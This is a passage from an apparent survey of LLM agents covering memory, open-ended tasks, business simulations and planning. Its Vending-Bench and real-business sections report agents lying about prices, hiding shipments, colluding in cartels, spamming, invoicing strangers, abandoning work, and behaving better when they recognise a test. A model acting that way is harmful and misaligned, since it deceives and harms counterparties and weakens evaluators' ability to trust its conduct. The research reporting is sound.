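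Agents with memory can also fail when facts change. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents on customer support, computer operations and personal assistance. In the hardest tasks, a user states a fact, such as an agreed refund, in one session and revises it in another, and a later task requires the latest value. Without memory, the agents always failed. With embedding search, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 35 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the area, because the search returned old and new values together without showing which was newer. With a store that overwrote old values, it succeeded in 75 to 100 percent. Adding embedding search to that store lowered the success rate because the search brought back outdated values.

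Even when the search returned the correct value, the agent acted on it in only 30 of 55 cases. GPT-4.1-mini is an old, small model, but a spot check with Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern. Overwriting has a drawback too, since the agent can no longer tell what address a customer had when an order shipped. Keeping old values with dates would avoid this, provided the retrieval step passes the dates to the agent.

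These problems probably get worse over time. In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), every model and memory agent tested remembered less reliably when its history covered three months instead of a week and contained more changes.

More surprisingly, an agent's memory can become less useful as the agent keeps revising it. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models turn their experience into general lessons and revise these after each new batch of problems. They took 33 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, though not on every attempt, and built the memory from the correct solutions. The success rate per attempt was 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5 percent after ten.

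The decline also occurred in newer models when they managed the memory themselves through a coding agent. The table gives their accuracy on similar puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models benefited from memory at first, but by the end only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with it than without it. Zhang and colleagues found that the models merged lessons from unrelated puzzles and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Each revision then built on the mistakes of the last, much as repeated compaction loses details. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 reached 43.2 percent accuracy with constant rewriting and 76.6 percent with the original records. Raw records keep growing, so relying on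 them won't work indefinitely, but these results are a good reason not to delete them after summarising.

A lesson can also be wrong from the start. If a run fails, the agent learns only that it failed, and has to guess which of its many actions was responsible. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a household game in which an agent had a stored rule that a task was over once an object lay beside a lit lamp. The run that produced the rule contradicted it, but the agent had only the rule. It followed the rule and failed a task it could do without memory.

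Lee and colleagues collected 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model judged that in 52 percent of them the agent failed because it followed a stored item that was wrong, didn't apply, was misread or was worse than another it had overlooked. The remaining failures had no visible link to memory. Some of these happened by chance, since the agent also failed 9.7 percent of its usual successes when rerun without memory. Studies that count failures with memory need this comparison to avoid mistaking ordinary variation for harm caused by memory.

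Lee and colleagues' remedy is to link each lesson to the original record and tell the agent to check that record when the lesson is vague, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links. With the links, the agent failed 4.5 percent of the tasks it normally solved, compared with 6.5 percent with the lessons alone. But they built the memory once and did not update it. The hotel's agent could use a link to the original record to find out why it once concluded that billing adds the leap day, but not that the billing team has since changed the system.

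## Acting where the task has no fixed end

The hotel company's agent had 600 broken tests to fix, and it was finished when the last one passed. Suppose the company now asks it to keep the booking software in good order. This task has no fixed end, so the agent has to keep choosing what to work on and judging whether each result is good enough. The model therefore has to produce most of the goals gₜ, which are given in Du's equations.

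The hard part of open-ended work for an agent is judging its own results. A failing test shows an agent that something is wrong, but in open-ended work the model often has to judge the outcome itself. Research that Chen and colleagues survey found that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by checking it themselves, unless the check draws on outside evidence. An agent without a fixed task therefore depends heavily on feedback from its environment.

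### Voyager

Minecraft is a video game with no set objective. Players explore a landscape of blocks, gather materials and make tools, and better tools give access to better materials, from wood through stone and iron to diamond. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an agent that played it with GPT-4 and chose its own tasks. One cycle went as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposed the next task. Its prompt contained the overall aim (to discover as many diverse things as possible), a warning not to pick anything too hard, the agent's inventory and surroundings, and the tasks it had completed or failed so far. Wang and colleagues call this the automatic curriculum. In a desert, it might propose collecting sand and cactus before iron.
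2. The harness retrieved the five most relevant programs from the skill library, and GPT-4 wrote a new JavaScript program for the task, which could call the old ones.
3. The harness ran the program in the game and returned what happened. The game might report that the agent needed two more planks to make sticks, or the program might stop with an error because Minecraft has no acacia axe. GPT-4 then revised the program.
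4. A separate GPT-4 prompt, the critic, received the task and the agent's current state. It judged whether the task was complete and, if not, suggested what to do.
5. Once the critic accepted the result, the harness stored the program in the library under an embedding of its description. After four unsuccessful rounds, the harness dropped the task, and the curriculum could propose it again later.

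GPT-4 itself never changed. Everything the agent learned was in the library and the list of past tasks.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents that Wang and colleagues compared it with. They also removed its parts one at a time. With tasks in random order, Voyager found 93 percent fewer items, because many tasks are impossible until the agent has done others. A curriculum written by hand also did worse than the automatic one, since it took no account of the agent's situation. Without the critic, the agent found 73 percent fewer items, as it had no good way to tell when to retry and when to move on. Without the skill library, it made progress at first but levelled off later.

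The choice of task therefore mattered most in this experiment. GPT-4 was unusually well placed to choose tasks because the internet is full of advice about Minecraft, whereas nobody has written a guide to the hotel's booking software.

In its most quoted result, Voyager reached milestones up to 15.3 times faster than earlier agents. The table gives the average number of prompting rounds over three runs.

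| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |

The 15.3 figure comes from dividing AutoGPT's 92 rounds for a wooden tool by Voyager's 6. Du presents it as the effect of removing the skill library, but Voyager without the library needed only 7 rounds. The comparison with AutoGPT is also loose, because AutoGPT's results varied widely between runs and Wang and colleagues had to adapt it to Minecraft from a system built for text tasks.

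Wang and colleagues also tested the library by putting Voyager into a new world with an empty inventory and setting it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 of 12 without it, but the library cut the number of rounds by between a fifth and a half, depending on the task. The library's tested programs also helped AutoGPT, which had not written them. AutoGPT failed every attempt on its own and succeeded in four when it could use the library.

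The curriculum sometimes generated tasks that required a copper sword, which does not exist in the game, and the critic once did not count spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. Such mistakes did little harm in Minecraft because the game rejects an impossible recipe immediately and the harness can abandon the task after four rounds.

### Skill libraries after Voyager

Voyager received text descriptions of its surroundings from the game's programming interface, so it couldn't see what it had built. When it tried to build a house, people had to look at the result and tell it what was wrong. *VoyagerVision* (2025) keeps Voyager's three-part design and adds screenshots so that a model, rather than a person, can evaluate the structure.

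The same idea is now used outside games to store office procedures. Anthropic introduced Agent Skills in October 2025. Each skill is a folder with written instructions and sometimes scripts. The model starts with only the name and a short description of each skill, and it opens the folder when a task needs it. This keeps a large library from filling the context window. Every program in Voyager's library had worked at least once, but a skill folder doesn't have to pass any check before an agent relies on it.

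Without that check, lessons can get worse. Zhang and colleagues found that written lessons became less useful as models kept revising them. A program that ran successfully is better evidence than a model's account of why a run succeeded, but it can still go out of date. If somebody renames the hotel's test database, the script that resets it will fail or do something worse.

### Long games of Pokémon

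Pokémon Red and Blue, two versions of a 1996 Japanese role-playing game, have an ending, but to reach it a player has to explore towns and caves, train a team and beat a series of opponents over thousands of moves. The game gives few instructions, so an agent has to set most of its intermediate goals itself.

In February 2025, Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon. The harness gave the model screenshots, some information from the game's memory, a tool for pressing buttons and notes it could edit. The model beat three of the eight gym leaders, while an earlier Claude model could not leave the first house. It also spent more than three days in one cave, partly because it misread the screen and returned to places it had already tried.

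Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, on a stream run by Joel Zhang, an independent engineer. His harness turned the map into text, recorded which areas the agent had explored, and provided sub-agents for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, the first complete game took 813 hours, during which Zhang was still changing the harness. A second game with a finished harness took about half as long. GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in August 2025 in roughly a third of the steps that OpenAI's older o3 model needed.

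These games are poor evidence about which company has the better model because the harnesses differed so much. The agents' failures are more informative. Gemini spent many hours in Pokémon Blue looking for tea to get past a thirsty guard. The player needs tea in a remake of the game, but Pokémon Blue has none. The false goal had entered the agent's notes and summaries, so each new stretch of play began with it. According to Google's report, the agent also tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens.

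### A simulated vending machine

Nothing in the game showed Gemini that the tea didn't exist. False beliefs are even harder to detect when running a business, because slow sales can have many causes. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulated a vending machine business to test whether agents stay coherent, meaning that their actions keep serving one goal and one plan. According to IntuitionLabs, Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs in 2023 to prepare for businesses that AI agents run without people.

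The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for a vending machine. It looks up products, orders them from wholesalers by email, and directs a sub-agent that fills the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices. The sub-agent stands in for a human helper, and GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies.

A formula calculates each product's sales from a reference price, the normal daily sales at that price, and an elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for each 1 percent change in price. For example, a soda might have a reference price of $2.00, normal sales of ten a day and an elasticity of −1.5. At $2.40, 20 percent above the reference price, the machine would sell about 30 percent fewer, or seven. If each can costs the agent $1.20, its daily profit would still rise from $8.00 to $8.40. The agent is never given these values and has to infer them from its sales, which also vary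 with the weekday, the season, the weather and the choice of products.

The model received the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and had three places to store notes. Runs lasted up to 2,000 messages, and most used about 25 million tokens over five to ten hours. Each model had five runs, and one person who had never seen the task played once, for five hours. The table shows some participants' final net worth, counting cash and unsold stock.

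| Participant | Average | Worst run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Person | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, but in its best it tracked each product's average daily sales and worked out that weekends were busier, which the person had not noticed.

Most breakdowns began when the agent tried to restock the machine before the goods had arrived. A wholesaler's email gave a delivery date, and the agent sent its helper to restock that morning, although the goods were due later in the day. The helper reported an error, and the agent could have tried again in the afternoon. Instead, in its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to executives who did not exist, declared the business closed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. It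 then refused to act for hundreds of messages, although the harness kept prompting it to continue. o3-mini made the same mistake and later stopped producing valid tool calls, so for about 1,300 messages it described actions without taking them. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a long breakdown when it compared the date of an email with the date of its failed restocking.

### Did the context window cause the breakdowns?

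Backlund and Petersson argue that full context windows did not cause the models to stop selling. They compared the average day each of nine models stopped selling with the average day its 30,000-token window filled, and found a correlation of only 0.167. But this low figure depends on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its window on day 111. Among the other eight, the correlation is about 0.8.

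The rest of their evidence is stronger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context window was full, and all the models could accept far more than 30,000 tokens. The trajectories also show an identifiable trigger unrelated to context length, the misread delivery date. But GPT-4o mini did worse with larger windows when Backlund and Petersson tested it at 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. So a full window probably didn't set off the breakdowns, though a long history may have made it harder for the models to recover.

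Vending-Bench also tested removing the daily fee, which should have made the business easier to run. GPT-4o mini sold no more than before, because it got stuck repeatedly waiting for the next day. An idle agent visibly fails a task with a deadline, but an open-ended task needs a penalty for waiting, or someone checking, for the failure to show.

### Steadier models in a harder market

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lengthens the simulation to a full year and scores only the final bank balance. Some suppliers now overcharge or change the terms of a deal, reliable ones can go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

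| Model | Average balance after a year | Reported in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | November |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | September |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | September |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | September |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | September |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | September |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | September |

The two November figures come from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, and the others from Andon Labs itself.

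The best models no longer break down partway through the year. Andon Labs reports that these models use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by bargaining hard or finding better suppliers. Their results also vary less. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, with a margin of $1,074. Andon Labs once estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, so there is still plenty of room for improvement. The models differ in cost as much as in profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts model fees for a year at $104 for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for GPT-6 Astra.

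A bank balance doesn't show how the agent earned the money. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its previous supplier's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so simple recall errors don't explain these cases. Lying wasn't necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned more than all three.

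Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, in which several agents have machines at the same location. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, though it earned less than Opus 5 in the single-player test.

Several newer benchmarks simulate other shops, including online stores and a supermarket. *AutoVend* (2026) has agents run vending machines at several sites and scores their work at each one, because a final total shows little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

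### When the agent recognises the test

Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, behind several older models. 新智元 reports that the model recognised the benchmark and recalled from the published paper how the simulation sets prices and sales. When a supplier closed down, the model took it for a trick, and it suspected the companies it dealt with were fake. It placed small orders, which ruled out wholesale discounts, and paid about 40 percent more than other agents for the same goods. Andon Labs attributes only part of the poor result to this caution, since the model also bargained poorly and lost track of information.

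The model's suspicions were partly correct, because the rules include dishonest and failing suppliers. But when a model treats its customers as fictional, its behavior no longer shows how it would run a real business, and its score may understate its ability.

Recognising a test can also make a model look more honest than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when one added line said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, a model can recognise Vending-Bench without any such line, so good conduct there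 is weak evidence of good conduct elsewhere.

In Anthropic's own tests, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43 percent of audit transcripts for the related model Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic reports how often this happens but not how much, or in which direction, it changes the model's behaviour.

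### Real shops

Tests with real customers avoid this problem, or at least mean that the model's suspicions are wrong. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service, while Andon Labs staff did the physical work.

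The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the model did not accept. It sold metal cubes below cost after employees asked for them, told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and gave discounts to people who argued for them. Around 1 April it claimed it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blazer. The original Vending-Bench could not have shown that customers could argue the model into discounts, because it simulated customers with a formula.

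In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools for tracking costs and customers. They also had to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop then mostly made a profit. An additional agent acting as chief executive helped little, since it approved most requests for lenient treatment. The models and the tools changed together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

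Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* says that agents were by then running seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Andon Labs drew on these deployments when it designed the dishonest suppliers and refund demands in Vending-Bench 2. The office customers were friendly, knew about the experiment and enjoyed it. A café in Stockholm was a harder setting. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that a Gemini model lost $6,000 there before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model.

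### Finding customers

An agent that starts a business from nothing must decide what to sell and find buyers, while one that runs a vending machine or an office shop already has potential customers nearby. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which seven agents each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing and had spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on model fees.

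Almost all of the agents chose to sleep most of the time, one for over 40 hours in a row, much as GPT-4o mini had waited when the vending machine cost nothing. Others acted harmfully. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it switched to invoices and billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately.

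Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026) sets a similar task with more money and stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), every business had $1,000, a bank account, a way to take payments, a website and email. The rules required delivery within 24 hours and banned unsolicited messages, a ban that excluded the methods Grok and Qwen had used.

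| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money even before counting the cost of running the models, so an agent that did nothing would have beaten them all. GPT-6.2 Astra came first only because it spent little. It applied the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor it could have served in time.

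Fable 5.2 came closest to running a real business. It sold energy reports to builders and same-day programmes for funerals, but spent more on advertising than it earned. Faisal reports that 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. Seventy-seven hours is very little time for a new company to become profitable, so the losses alone are weak evidence of how these agents would do over a year.

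### How far simulated results carry over

On the evidence so far, simulations are better at finding some weaknesses than at predicting success. Vending-Bench showed that some agents could not recover from a late delivery, and that finding didn't depend on realistic customers. Its ranking is harder to apply elsewhere. Fable 5.2 was twelfth in the simulated year but made 11 of the 12 real sales. GPT-6 Astra was near the top in simulation, and its successor led the real test by profit without selling anything. The real test used five businesses per model and a different kind of business, so its results don't disprove the simulated ranking, but they give little reason to rely on it.

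The skills involved are also different. Voyager could tell within seconds whether it had made a stone shovel. In the simulated vending business, sales respond to price by a fixed formula, so an agent can learn from repeated trials. An agent running a new company with no sales has to work out whether the product, the price, the advertisement or the website is at fault, and it may have only three days and one attempt. Even when the assignment is clear, real work can be beyond the newest models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

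Nobody can rerun the same week of a real-world test with another model. According to ZenML, Andon Labs now copies the state of a real business into a simulation and tests agents from that point, so every model starts from the same realistic position. The customers are simulated from then on, so the method should work best for decisions that depend mainly on the business's existing records, such as what to reorder.

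## Planning and replanning

Suppose a manager asks the hotel company's agent to set up a 10 percent discount on stays of a week or more. The goal is clear, but the agent has to work out the steps. A plan is a sequence of steps that an agent commits to but can revise. The agent commits to a plan so that it doesn't have to rethink the whole job after every tool call. It needs to be able to revise the plan because the first version is based partly on guesses.

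### One step at a time, or the whole plan first

The agent could write a full plan before it does anything: find the function that calculates prices, add the discount, update the tests, publish the change, and email the marketing team that the discount is live. This plan wrongly assumes that the website gets its prices from that function, when it reads them from a table that the billing team maintains. If the harness runs all five steps without calling the model again, every step succeeds, but the marketing team receives an email announcing a discount that isn't live.

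An agent that chooses one step at a time, as in *ReAct*, may start by wrongly assuming that a website uses a particular function. But the model receives the function's code before it chooses an edit, so it might notice a comment saying that the website no longer uses the function. This approach requires a model call for each step.

A compromise is to plan everything first and call the model again only when a step fails. This would help if somebody had deleted the function, because the first step would fail to find it. It doesn't help with the price table, because no step fails.

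Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared the compromise with the step-by-step approach. In symbols, with q for the user's question and ~ for "the model generates":

Step by step: aₜ ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

Full plan: (a₁, …, a_T) ~ π(q)

New plan after step k fails: P′ ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ)

When the second agent replans, it has the same kind of information as the first. It just uses that information later.

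Four models answered questions by querying databases or searching Wikipedia. Planning first was more accurate in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and it typically used a third to half as many tokens. The three combinations below show how much the results varied.

| Questions and model | Accuracy, full plan | Accuracy, step by step | Input tokens, full plan | Input tokens, step by step |
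| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KQA Pro, GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
| GrailQA, Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5% | 69.1% | 14,493 | 51,923 |
| Combined HotpotQA, Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

The token figures probably overstate the money saved, since a step-by-step agent keeps resending the same tool descriptions, and providers charge less for repeated text they have cached.

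Gemini 3 Flash did badly when it worked step by step, partly because it often repeated an identical tool call. On the combined HotpotQA questions, it did this in 45.5 percent of cases, compared with 5.9 percent when it planned first. In one case, it had to find out which of two film directors was also a writer and producer. After several failed searches about the first director, the step-by-step agent sent the same search again, while the agent with a full plan turned to the second director and reworded its query. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write out the rest of the plan leads a model to change its strategy.

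These were well-defined questions about stable data, and a step counted as failed if it returned no valid result. Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step planning to remain useful where an agent has to explore.

### Breaking a job into parts

A bigger job, such as moving the booking system to a new database, needs too many steps for one list. The agent can divide it into subtasks and plan the details of each one when it gets there, but it also has to know which subtasks depend on others. For example, finding out whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees takes four tool calls. The agent can look up Google's figure at any time, but it has to identify the parent company before looking up that company's figure, and it compares the two figures last. The longest chain of dependent calls is three. In the experiments by Otani and colleagues, longer chains and more parallel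 branches generally lowered accuracy, regardless of how the agent planned.

Dividing a task into subtasks can also go wrong. *One STEP at a time* (2024) points out that a plan made before any contact with the environment may contain unrealistic subtasks. Chen and colleagues describe a system called Plan-and-Act, which addresses this by training one model to plan and another to execute. The planner learns from successful runs, each paired with a feasible plan that would have produced it. Chen and colleagues also report that dividing a task more finely doesn't always help, because the instructions for a subtask may not fit what the agent finds when it starts that subtask.

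Another option is to let conventional software do the planning. In LLM+P, a system from 2023, the language model only translates the problem into a formal language, and a classical planning program finds the steps. Someone must state the rules of the setting precisely, which is realistic for a warehouse puzzle but much less so for running a hotel.

### Searching over alternatives

The agents described so far have one plan at a time, but an agent can also try several continuations and develop the most promising. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) does this by adapting the tree search used in strong Go programs. Each node of the tree is a state, which consists of the task and the actions and observations so far. From a chosen node, the model proposes several actions, typically five, and the environment carries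 out each one. The model scores the resulting states, and the search continues down the best branch until an attempt ends. The harness then updates the scores along that path. If the attempt failed, the model also writes a critique for later attempts, as in *Reflexion*.

At each level, the search picks the state s with the highest value of

UCT(s) = V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s))

V(s) is the estimated value of the state, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited it, and N(p) is the number of visits to its parent. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for states the search has rarely visited. The weight w is normally 1.

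Suppose the hotel's agent has three ways to repair a date function and has made ten visits so far:

| Option | Value V | Visits N | Bonus | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a leap-year rule | 0.80 | 6 | 0.62 | 1.42 |
| Use a standard date library | 0.50 | 3 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| Change the time-zone conversion | 0.40 | 1 | 1.52 | 1.92 |

The search picks the time-zone option, although it has the lowest value, because one visit is little evidence. If the second visit earns a reward of 0, the option's value falls to (0.40 × 1 + 0) / 2 = 0.20 and its total to 1.30. The leap-year rule then has the highest total, 1.43, so the search returns to it.

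With GPT-3.5, this method answered 63 percent of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 32 percent for *ReAct* and 38 percent for the best of many separate *ReAct* attempts. But the test environment revealed whether each submitted answer was right, feedback that few real tasks provide. The search also relied heavily on the model's scores for unfinished attempts, and accuracy fell to 37 percent without them.

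Returning to an earlier state is the harder problem. Zhou and colleagues note that an agent can often do this by restoring the earlier text. This resets the model's context, but it resets the environment only if the agent was working in a copy or its actions changed nothing. The hotel's agent can test five versions of a function in separate copies of the code, but it can't send an angry guest five emails and keep the one that works best. WebShop, where the search raised the success rate from 28 to 38 percent, is a simulated store, so an unwanted purchase there costs nothing.

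### Predicting consequences before acting

An agent that can't undo an action can try to predict its result. A world model is anything that makes such predictions. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, write it as

ŝₜ₊₁ = f̂(sₜ, aₜ)

where f̂ takes the current state and a possible action and returns a predicted next state. The agent can feed each prediction back in, look several steps ahead, and choose the sequence with the best predicted total. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023), the language model itself makes the predictions, and a tree search runs over these imagined states instead of real ones.

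Looking ahead helps when the most plausible first step wouldn't solve the problem. In the discount example, editing the price function is a one-line change and might score 0.9 for plausibility, while asking the billing team for access to the table might score 0.6. An agent that always chooses the step with the highest immediate score edits the function. If it first predicted what the website would show after the edit, it could find that the price stays the same.

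In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions that required following links through a database. Agents that judged only the next step often chose a tempting wrong one at the start and rarely recovered. All strategies did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all failed when they forced a tempting wrong one. Keeping several candidate paths helped little if the agent still ranked them by immediate scores.

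They also prove that an agent that chooses one step at a time can do arbitrarily badly, and that in some environments a single step of lookahead is enough to find the best path. But the proof assumes that the lookahead uses the environment's true rules. Real agents have to predict what their actions will do, and Chen and colleagues report that these predictions become less accurate as the imagined sequence gets longer. A model that wrongly assumes the website uses the price function will also predict that the edit works.

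### Exploring before committing

An agent can correct such beliefs by looking around before it plans. The Map-then-Act method of May 2026, by Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, turns this into a separate phase:

1. Once per environment, the agent practises on training tasks and writes down general rules, such as which commands the environment accepts and which errors recur.
2. At the start of each new task, it explores and builds a map of where things are and what it can do with them. In a household game, it might record that the mug is in the cabinet and that the microwave heats food.
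3. It then carries out the task with the rules and the map in its context.

Exploration ends once the agent has stopped adding facts to the map and most of its observations are repeats. To measure familiarity, the harness scores each observation as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has made it, so a fourth sighting scores 0.5. If these conditions are never met, exploration ends at a fixed limit, which is 15 steps in one configuration.

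All methods had the same step budget, which included exploration. The table shows success rates in percent for *ReAct* and then for Map-then-Act. TextCraft involves crafting items from recipes, and ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments.

| Model | ALFWorld | TextCraft | ScienceWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 31.8 → 61.1 | 31.8 → 71.9 | 13.9 → 24.3 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 75.2 → 82.6 | 94.7 → 99.6 | 41.3 → 53.3 |
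| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.6 → 99.6 | 98.8 → 99.5 | 32.3 → 41.2 |

The small model gained most. DeepSeek V4 Pro had little room to improve in two of the environments but gained almost nine points in ScienceWorld. Mapping before acting generally helped more than doing both at once. The task-specific map also mattered more than the general rules. Without the map, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 55.0 percent in ALFWorld, slightly below its 58.5 percent with plain *ReAct*.

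The method also helped Claude 4.6 Opus in 22 of 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that gives the player no rules or goals. In the six games listed in the main results, *ReAct* completed one level in total, while Map-then-Act completed two to four in each. Newer models have since done far better on ARC-AGI-3, so the *ReAct* result no longer shows a limit on what agents can do without a map.

A map can go out of date, so Liu, Ye and colleagues also moved the target object partway through ALFWorld tasks. They compared two small models, one trained on 2,000 examples of mapping and then acting, the other on 2,000 expert solutions. The success rate of the model trained on mapping fell from 87.1 to 79.5 percent, and it needed 7.3 extra steps. The model trained on expert solutions fell from 78.2 to 64.8 percent and needed 13 extra steps. Practice in exploring seems to have improved both the agent's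 first plan and its replanning.

Exploration is riskier outside a game. An agent can safely open every cabinet in a simulated kitchen or read a hotel's configuration files, but pressing a "refund all" button to learn what it does could refund every guest.

### Plans built from past tasks

The rules from Map-then-Act's first phase carry over to later tasks, but each map covers only one task. *M-Plan* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that stores whole plans and their outcomes. When a task arrives, the harness retrieves two similar successes and one failure. One prompt turns the successes into milestones for the new task, and another adds warnings and useful details. A third prompt gives a hint only when the agent makes an invalid move or gets stuck. The hint describes the agent's current state and milestone, what is still missing, and a correction for the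 next step. After the task, the harness tidies the record and stores it. The store starts empty and needs no prepared examples.

With Qwen3-32B, M-Plan succeeded in 99.3 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 94.3 percent for the best of three competing systems. It scored 56.5 percent against 46.8 percent in WebShop, and 52.8 percent against 25.6 percent on PDDL, a set of formal planning problems.

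Stored experience accounts for only part of the PDDL result. Without access to past cases, M-Plan still solved 42.5 percent of the tasks, far more than its competitors. Removing the hints it receives when stuck lowered the score slightly further, to 41.1 percent. The past cases and the hints therefore each added about ten points. M-Plan used roughly 170,000 tokens per PDDL task, more than two of its three competitors, which used 70,000 and 120,000, but in ALFWorld it used fewer than any of them.

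All of this took place in simulations that reject invalid moves, which makes it easy to tell when to give a hint. The hotel's agent would get no hint after editing the wrong price function, because that edit is valid.

### How often to plan

If plans go out of date, replanning before every action might seem safest. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. Llama 3.3 70B played 100 games at each planning frequency:

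| Llama 3.3 70B plans | Reward | Tokens generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

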